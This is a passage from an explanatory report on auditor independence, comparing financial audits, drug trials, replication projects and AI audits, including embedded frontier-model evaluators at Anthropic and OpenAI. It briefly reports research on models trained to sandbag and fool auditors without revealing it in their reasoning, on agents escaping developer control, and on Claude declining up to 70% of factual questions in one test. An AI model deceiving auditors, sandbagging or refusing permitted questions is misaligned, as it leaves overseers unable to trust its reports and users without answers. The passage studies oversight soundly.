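Planted flaws make scoring possible, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave more scattered traces.

Some planted flaws could be harder to find than accidental ones, though. Taylor and colleagues had one team train models specifically to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might but a careless one would not. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, but these models didn't need to reason about sandbagging to do it.

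The method used to train the test models alone makes a large difference to an auditor's success rate. In the *AuditBench* experiment, the average rate was 51% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confession, and 22% on models that had learned from examples and had stronger training against it. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a fault that arose naturally, so a developer that advertises its auditor's success rate should also say how it made the test models.

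These games mostly compare tools and levels of access, so they don't show how much an auditor loses by sharing a model family with its target. Claude solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts and found the behaviours planted in Llama models in 35.5%, but the flaws and the scoring were different. Measuring the effect of a shared model family would take the kind of experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, in which auditors built on related and unrelated models look for the same flaws.

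### Another vendor, a person or a fixed program

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on changing vendors comes from judge panels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the usual formula, two judges from one family are equivalent to 1.31 independent judges, and two from different families to 1.49. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. It beat every individual judge, which Kohli's panel failed to do on most tasks.

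Kohli found a smaller difference between families. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined judges from different developers, and the closest pair was Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's value from 2.18 independent judges to 1.93. An auditor would probably do better to test judges on cases with known answers and choose the one whose mistakes overlap least with those of the developer's model.

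Human annotators seem to resemble one another less than AI judges do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, on tasks where nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. It also doesn't measure how much people resemble the models, so people may still find the same cases hard as AI models do.

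When the auditor can say exactly what to look for, a fixed program avoids the problem. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) compared such a program with GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model than the auditors in the earlier games. The targets were statistical models, not language models, and predicted whether stroke patients would die or become dependent on others. The researchers planted one flaw, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients, in each of 24 models and included eight models without planted flaws. Neither auditor could see inside the models.

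GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, and the program found all 24. The comparison favoured the program, because the researchers wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw they had planted, and GPT-6 Astra did not have that information.

It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports in total, because each named something definite, such as a group of patients or an age at which the predicted risk jumped. Of these reports, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor could therefore use an AI model to search widely and a fixed program to confirm what it finds.

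## What the records of financial audits and scientific studies show

Researchers don't know how many faults the checkers missed in real audits and studies because, unlike in an auditing game, nobody planted the faults. But the records cover thousands of audits and studies by people with real clients and careers.

The main weakness of these records is selection. Companies choose their auditors and drug companies choose which trials to fund, so a link between a financial tie and a bad result may have another cause. Suppose 100 companies have aggressive managers and 100 have cautious ones. Whoever audits them, 40% of the aggressive companies and 10% of the cautious ones overstate their results. If 80 of the aggressive companies and 20 of the cautious ones buy a lot of consulting from their auditor, 34% of the heavy buyers will overstate their results, compared with 16% of the rest. The consulting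 fees would look harmful even though they had no effect. Selection can also hide a real effect, for example if auditors drop the clients that put the most pressure on them.

### Consulting fees and flattering accounts

In 2001, American companies began disclosing how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson compared those fees with the companies' accounts. Companies that paid more for other services more often reported small earnings surprises, such as profits that just beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger discretionary accruals. An accrual is part of a company's profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as a sale on credit. Researchers estimate a company's expected accruals from figures such as its sales, and attribute the difference to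 its managers' discretion.

Higher audit fees went with the opposite pattern. This counts somewhat against the idea that all money from a client harms an audit, although a larger audit fee may simply pay for more work. *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that shares in companies with unexpectedly high fees for non-audit services tended to do worse on the day the fees were disclosed. The researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors were concerned about audit quality.

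DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings, so a compromised auditor should issue fewer of them. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees.

Both findings could be right. An auditor might let a client raise its reported profit by a cent a share but refuse to hide a looming bankruptcy, because hiding it would bring lawsuits. However, both measures, accruals and going-concern opinions, are weak. Fast-growing companies can have unusual accruals for innocent reasons, and Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew argued in 2003 that the accruals result depended on how researchers adjusted for a company's performance. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* also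 points out that studies may find no link because these measures are too crude to reveal one.

Neither study tests the client-pays model, because every auditor in the data was paid by the company it audited. The researchers could compare large fees with small ones, but they couldn't compare auditors paid by clients with auditors paid by someone else.

### New partners and new firms

There is less evidence for rotation than its popularity with lawmakers suggests. Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential PCAOB data to follow American audit partners through their permitted five years. They found no evidence that audit quality declined during a partner's term, and little evidence that it improved when a new partner took over. The limit may still be useful, because no partner could stay long enough for them to test how a much longer term, such as fifteen years, would affect quality.

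Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a compulsory change than later in the new firm's term. New auditors apparently take time to learn the business, as critics of compulsory changes had predicted. Because the rule covered all listed companies, the study had no similar Italian companies exempt from it for comparison, and so could not show whether auditors were more careful because they knew another firm would replace them.

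### When inspectors arrive

Researchers have better comparisons for studying inspection, because the PCAOB began inspecting different audit firms at different times and some countries kept it out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether the PCAOB could inspect them. The two groups appeared similar before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The pattern held whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

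Countries that admit foreign inspectors may be improving their financial rules in other ways at the same time. A common starting point makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted audited figures more after inspections of auditors began. Investors should react more strongly to earnings news, good or bad, when they believe the numbers, so the researchers measured how far a company's share price moved for a given earnings surprise in the three days around the announcement. After the PCAOB began inspecting the large American audit firms, this reaction grew by almost 20% relative to foreign companies whose auditors it did not yet inspect. A surprise that would once have moved a share price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%.

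Congress had passed many other reforms in the same law, so the researchers also studied small audit firms, whose first PCAOB inspections were spread over three years. The reaction to earnings news again rose after inspection. The increase was not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, where a general recovery from the Enron scandal should have been strongest.

This is good evidence that inspection made investors more confident, but their confidence could have been mistaken. The method measures the combined effect of new standards, inspections and penalties, without separating their effects or counting their costs. Two of the researchers held advisory or research posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study.

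*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that audit firms issued more adverse opinions about clients' internal controls after inspectors found more faults in the firms' audits of such controls. Inspections may also improve audits that inspectors cannot examine. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors also had clients there. A first PCAOB inspection of the auditor improved these companies' audits too.

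*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* found that foreign companies raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. An AI developer might find it easier to get insurance or win cautious customers if somebody inspected its auditor, and so have a commercial reason to want a strict auditor.

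### From 26% to 8%

The PCAOB's headline measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. The client's accounts may still have been correct in these cases. The figures below cover the six largest firms and come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audit firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
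|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, and fewer than 30 at each of the other two firms. They select most audits for apparent risk, so the rates do not describe a firm's average audit. Auditors of brokerages do much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a 2025 fault rate of 66%, down from more than 75% the year before.

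EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions the Big Four's results. If the recent trend had continued, their deficiency rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%. Instead it fell from 20% to 8%, and the article puts the odds of a drop that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Bad luck in earlier years is therefore an unlikely explanation, but inspectors could still have picked easier audits in 2025.

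The article suggests that the PCAOB's new board removed findings its staff had proposed. Audit firms see a draft report and have 30 days to challenge it. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but the latest ones are spread over nine weeks, which could mean that some firms contested their findings. The PCAOB also published a staff analysis of the earlier improvement but not of this much bigger one.

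The new board may not have caused the whole fall. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms* reported that early results from the 2025 inspections were already better, when the PCAOB still had an acting chair. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, although they have less political influence than the Big Four. Either more lenient inspectors or better audits could explain both facts.

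The longer record makes it hard to take either rises or falls in the rates at face value. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 26% in 2022. The pandemic disrupted audits, but it seems unlikely that their quality halved in two years and then more than tripled in three. Inspectors probably caused some of the change. The trend may also differ outside the United States. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a 2025 survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions that recorded more problems at the same six international networks.

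The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) cautions that inspection reports measure compliance with standards and are not a full assessment of a firm. That caution usually benefits audit firms, but it also applies to an unusually good year. Audit committees can ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports, but investors can't because the law makes the process confidential.

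### Who finds the fraud

External auditors uncover only a small share of known frauds. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal auditors 15% and external auditors about 2%, although 83% of the defrauded employers had external audits of their accounts.

The 2% figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. Most of the cases involved theft, and the median loss was $104,000, which is too small to matter to the accounts of a large company. Only 6% involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that external auditors most need to catch. The frauds that external auditors found typically caused losses more than three times the overall median.

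In the same data, victims that used surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and discovered the fraud in 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for the others. This fits the success of unannounced back-checks in Gujarat, but employers that pay for surprise audits probably also watch their staff more closely in other ways. The data also cover only cases that examiners had already investigated, so they cannot show how many frauds surprise audits prevented or how many went undetected.

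*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) used about 800 news articles per case to trace who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Auditors exposed 10% of the frauds, fewer than employees (17%), journalists (13%) or industry regulators (13%), but slightly more than the SEC (7%).

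Auditors had a reason to keep quiet, because those who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not. The researchers found no significant evidence that exposing fraud won them other clients. These findings give little support to DeAngelo's argument that a reputation for honesty pays for itself, at least for auditors who go public.

The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. A new auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud may have contributed, but auditors were also under far more suspicion. Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The government often pays the bills in healthcare, and people who report fraud against it can collect 15% to 30% of the money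 recovered. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of exposing fraud.

These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed. To estimate the rest, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American companies. Its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors were searching them for the next Enron. The researchers counted frauds that had begun before the scandal and calculated:

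chance of detection in normal times ≤ rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

If frauds came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, which were under extra scrutiny, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. The actual estimate was also about a third (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). This is an upper limit because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds. On this basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, although the estimate relies on allegations that companies settled out of court.

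The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Earlier researchers had found no difference in how often the two groups corrected their accounts, which supports the assumption. If it is wrong, the estimate of hidden fraud is too high.

Together, the two studies suggest that auditors publicly expose about 3% of frauds at large companies (10% of the third that come to light). This very rough estimate leaves out errors that auditors made companies correct before publication and frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an audit. Even so, it is low for a profession with such broad access. The Andersen episode also shows that changing auditors can matter a great deal when the new auditor has a strong reason to find its predecessor's mistakes. Routine rotation may not provide such a reason.

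### When a rating agency changed who paid

Credit-rating agencies provide the comparison that audit records lack. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and used to sell those grades to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

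When investors paid S&P and borrowers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P started charging borrowers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase occurred among bonds where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the borrowers were less creditworthy.

Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bond removes much of the selection problem, because differences between borrowers cannot explain why the ratings differ. However, something other than who paid for the ratings could have changed at S&P in 1974. The study also doesn't establish that the higher ratings were less accurate, because the ratings may have been too cautious when investors paid for them.

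This agrees with the Gujarat trial and with the experiment on accountants and imagined clients. Most studies of audit fees compare big fees with small ones and don't test whether having a client is itself enough to bias an auditor, so they conflict with those experiments less than they seem to. If having a client is enough, as the experiments with fixed fees suggested, a bigger fee might add little bias, and the fee studies would find no effect.

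Part of the disagreement probably reflects a real difference between actual audits and laboratory experiments. An auditor who hides a coming bankruptcy risks lawsuits and damage to her firm's reputation, and experiments usually leave those risks out. The risks may deter auditors from hiding the most visible failures but not from doing clients smaller favours. AI auditors currently face weaker versions of both risks. If every AI developer keeps paying its own auditor, researchers who study AI audits in ten years will have no comparison group either.

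### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug trials raise a similar question about whether funding influences findings, although the sponsor pays for the research itself rather than for a check on it. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, pooled 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

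Sponsored studies may report more favorable results because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only when earlier results look promising, whereas a public funder might test an old drug that nobody expects to help. But in sponsored studies, the conclusions also agreed with the results less often than in other studies, and choosing promising drugs does not explain that.

The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on standard measures of quality, and more of them kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Any bias may come from decisions that these measures do not cover, such as testing a new drug against too low a dose of its competitor. An AI auditor who confirms that a developer ran its safety tests properly could miss a similar problem if the developer chose easy tests.

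In 2005 the medical journal *JAMA* began requiring an academic statistician to analyse a trial's data independently before publication if the sponsoring company's own statisticians had analysed the trial. Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010) compared the three years before the rule with the three years after it, using the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* as controls. *JAMA* published fewer industry-funded trials after the change, and there was no similar fall at the other two journals.

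Companies probably took their papers to journals that asked for less, although the study could not rule out that *JAMA* had rejected more of them. The study also did not test whether the trials *JAMA* still published were more reliable. The journal dropped the rule in 2013. A strict checker competing with lenient ones may mostly lose business, which is a good argument for applying such a requirement to every journal, or every AI auditor, at once.

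### Half of the claims hold up

Large replication projects also test peer review, because reviewers and editors approved the original papers. In one of the largest, Tyner and colleagues (2026) coordinated new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018. With each paper weighted equally, 49% of the claims replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

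A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong. The new study may have missed a real effect by chance, or people may have changed since the first one. Replicators also favour studies that are cheap and quick to repeat, so their results are weak evidence about expensive or decades-long research. Still, reviewers who had no financial stake in these papers let through many claims that later failed to replicate.

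The result helps to interpret the gap between registered reports, in which researchers' first hypotheses succeeded 44% of the time, and ordinary psychology papers, in which they succeeded 96% of the time. If only 49% of the ordinary papers' positive results survived a new test, their success rate would fall to about 47%, close to the rate for registered reports. The two studies cover different papers, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that riskier ideas are not the main reason registered reports have fewer successes.

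Analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data. In a companion project, Aczel and colleagues (2026) had at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 published studies. Only about a third of the new analyses produced nearly the same numerical result as the original, though about three-quarters reached the same conclusion. *JAMA*'s independent statistician might therefore have disagreed with a sponsor's figures even if both were honest, and an AI developer could make the same argument if an auditor reanalysed its test results and got different figures.

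Some of the 49% may also be wrong. Replicators usually follow the original procedure as closely as possible, so they can repeat its faults, as in the brain-imaging case.

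## How AI audits have worked in practice

Two AI audit laws have been in force long enough to have a track record. New York City has enforced its bias audit requirement for hiring software since July 2023, and the first yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act were published in late 2024. Frontier AI developers have so far had no comparable duty, and outside evaluators negotiate the terms of their work with them.

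### New York's missing audits

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group chosen most often

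If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to stop using a tool whose ratio is below that.

The city's rules require an auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement, which is very close to the SEC's general standard. They disqualify anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor can take a job with either as soon as the audit ends.

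So few audits appeared that it is hard to judge how well this rule works. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers then asked employers to correct any errors. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) a notice telling applicants about the software.

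The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, thinks its software is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

Most of the audits that employers posted showed ratios above the warning level. These results may not be representative of hiring tools in general, because an employer that dislikes its result can decide that the law does not apply and post nothing, even if its auditor is fully independent.

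The New York State comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's press release (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

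The department would not have lost a fee by finding violations. But it seems to have looked in the wrong place when it checked employers' websites, since an employer that hides its use of the software would post nothing about it there.

### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an outside organisation to audit their compliance every year. The audit includes how they assess and reduce risks from their recommendation algorithms. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and publish the report.

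The Act's independence rule is stricter than New York's. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result.

Large professional firms got much of the work. In the first round, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok and FTI Consulting audited X, while Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a small specialist firm. EY also audits the financial accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Act does not forbid this, but EY could lose much more than a platform audit if it upset either client.

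The auditors judged each duty separately, and several of the first reports, including the one on X, ended in a negative overall opinion. This counts against the fear that auditors will always approve of the platforms that pay them. However, under the Commission's rules a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a minor lapse in paperwork can lead to the same result as a failure to protect children. Readers have to check the individual conclusions to see how serious the failures were.

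In 2021, before the Act passed, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned that auditors could be captured, because they might come to depend on the few very large platforms that would buy these audits. Keller argued in 2024 that platforms might change how they moderate users' posts to suit what auditors can easily count.

The Act requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks" but doesn't define how much reduction is enough, so auditors often had to work from the platform's own interpretation of its duties. An Illinois auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own safety framework will be in a similar position. In some of the first reports, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Outsiders could best have compared the auditors' judgement with the regulator's on those duties.

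### Who pays frontier evaluators, and who lets them in

The best-known evaluators of frontier models have tried to avoid depending on developers for money. METR, an American nonprofit, is funded by donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR also tells donors that it cannot take gifts made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of a model. The tokens used in a long test can easily be worth a large sum, so this is a real benefit, and the developer can withdraw it.

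In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work has grown since then, and according to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside those companies escape their control.

Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is covertly working against its developer, also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. An evaluator that sells products depends less on income from audits, but it may want to sell those products to the companies it evaluates.

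Government institutes' funding creates the fewest conflicts of interest, because taxpayers pay for their tests. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. But access still depends on agreements with the companies, and outsiders see few of the results. When Britain's AI Security Institute published early tests of four models from major companies, it identified them by colour instead of by name.

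Evaluators can fairly easily work without a developer's money, but working without its permission is much harder. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments used only public information and products. They also pointed out that readers rarely learn whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

Developers have some good reasons to restrict access. Giving an evaluator deep access to a model creates another way for someone to steal it. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) held workshops with 39 experts and matched each kind of access to the risks it creates. There are also few evaluators to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) attributes inconsistencies between assessments partly to the lack of technical standards.

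Evaluators sometimes need to hide their test questions from a developer, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which, according to Google's researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This protects the test without requiring the two sides to trust each other. The partners published only the method, not the model's score.

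### Internal audit

Internal auditors are the closest to a developer because they work for it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* how such a team could still have some independence. Its head would report to the board rather than to the managers whose work the team checks. The board would also approve the list of audit topics, so a safety manager could not keep an awkward one off it.

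One paper divides AI audits into three levels: the model itself, the systems around it (such as controls on who can use an unreleased model) and the company's decision-making (such as who can stop a release). It predicts that conclusions about the model will go out of date fastest. It cites a typical gap of about 110 days between major releases, so a company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. The rules on who can stop a release change much more slowly.

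Hardly anyone seems to have been doing the second and third kinds of audit in late 2025. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks mostly covered specific model abilities or ordinary information security. They found little evidence that anyone was checking whether a company as a whole followed its own safety framework.

A developer can also hire outsiders to do some or all of its internal auditing. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team in which an employee leads, outside specialists join, and only some of them see the most sensitive material. A fully outsourced team would look more independent, but it would give outsiders access to more of the company's secrets. In both cases the report goes to the board, and an investor or regulator who never sees it has to trust the board to act on it.

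### Evaluators with desks at the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Such evaluators would see training runs and internal use of models, which earlier testers usually could not see.

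More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any pay that depends on the findings. They say frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. They also want each developer to host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

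The arrangements so far vary widely.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator gets | Main limit or tie |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people, with company equipment and desks | Anthropic can require redaction of some sensitive findings |
| Accenture at Anthropic | A place inside the company for its evaluators | Anthropic pays, and Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models |
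| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months for six people, with selected models and training records | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
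| Goodfire at OpenAI | Access to analyse models' internal activity | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has power over redactions. Some redaction is hard to avoid when a report might describe how to get round a safeguard, so it matters whether METR can tell readers what is missing and how important it is.

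Accenture's role is harder to defend. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's model, and announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. This looks like the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want to rule out.

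OpenAI's evaluators have published more about their contracts, with the most detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version and can hear disputes.

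The biggest gap is that Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal models. One reason to put evaluators inside a company is to check models that nobody outside can test. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, the board committee would learn of it, but customers would not be told, at least until OpenAI released the model.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not to drop a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training methods meant to stop models scheming. That work gave Apollo useful knowledge, but it creates a mild self-review threat if Apollo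 now has to judge training that the work influenced.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, as Mowshowitz notes. He cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If an accounting firm's client had recently tried to buy the firm, investors would want to know whether the client might make another offer.

None of this matches the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than the pledge. Apollo has since complained that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). However, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict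 disclosures and cooling-off periods, which most developers have never published.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give companies this time so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense for a finding about the company's conduct, such as a test that staff skipped, because criminals could not exploit it.

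### Whether embedding is oversight

Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it will not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would usually be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

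Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have more authority. A bank cannot send them home, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a critical report, which may embarrass Anthropic, but Anthropic decides whether METR stays.

Bank regulators put examiners inside banks but manage the risk of friendships by limiting how long examiners stay and where they can work next. The American agency that supervises national banks normally moves the lead examiner of a large bank to other work after about five years. Federal law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. An AI developer and an evaluator could agree to similar limits without a law.

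### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than it would like, but that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on many of its tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

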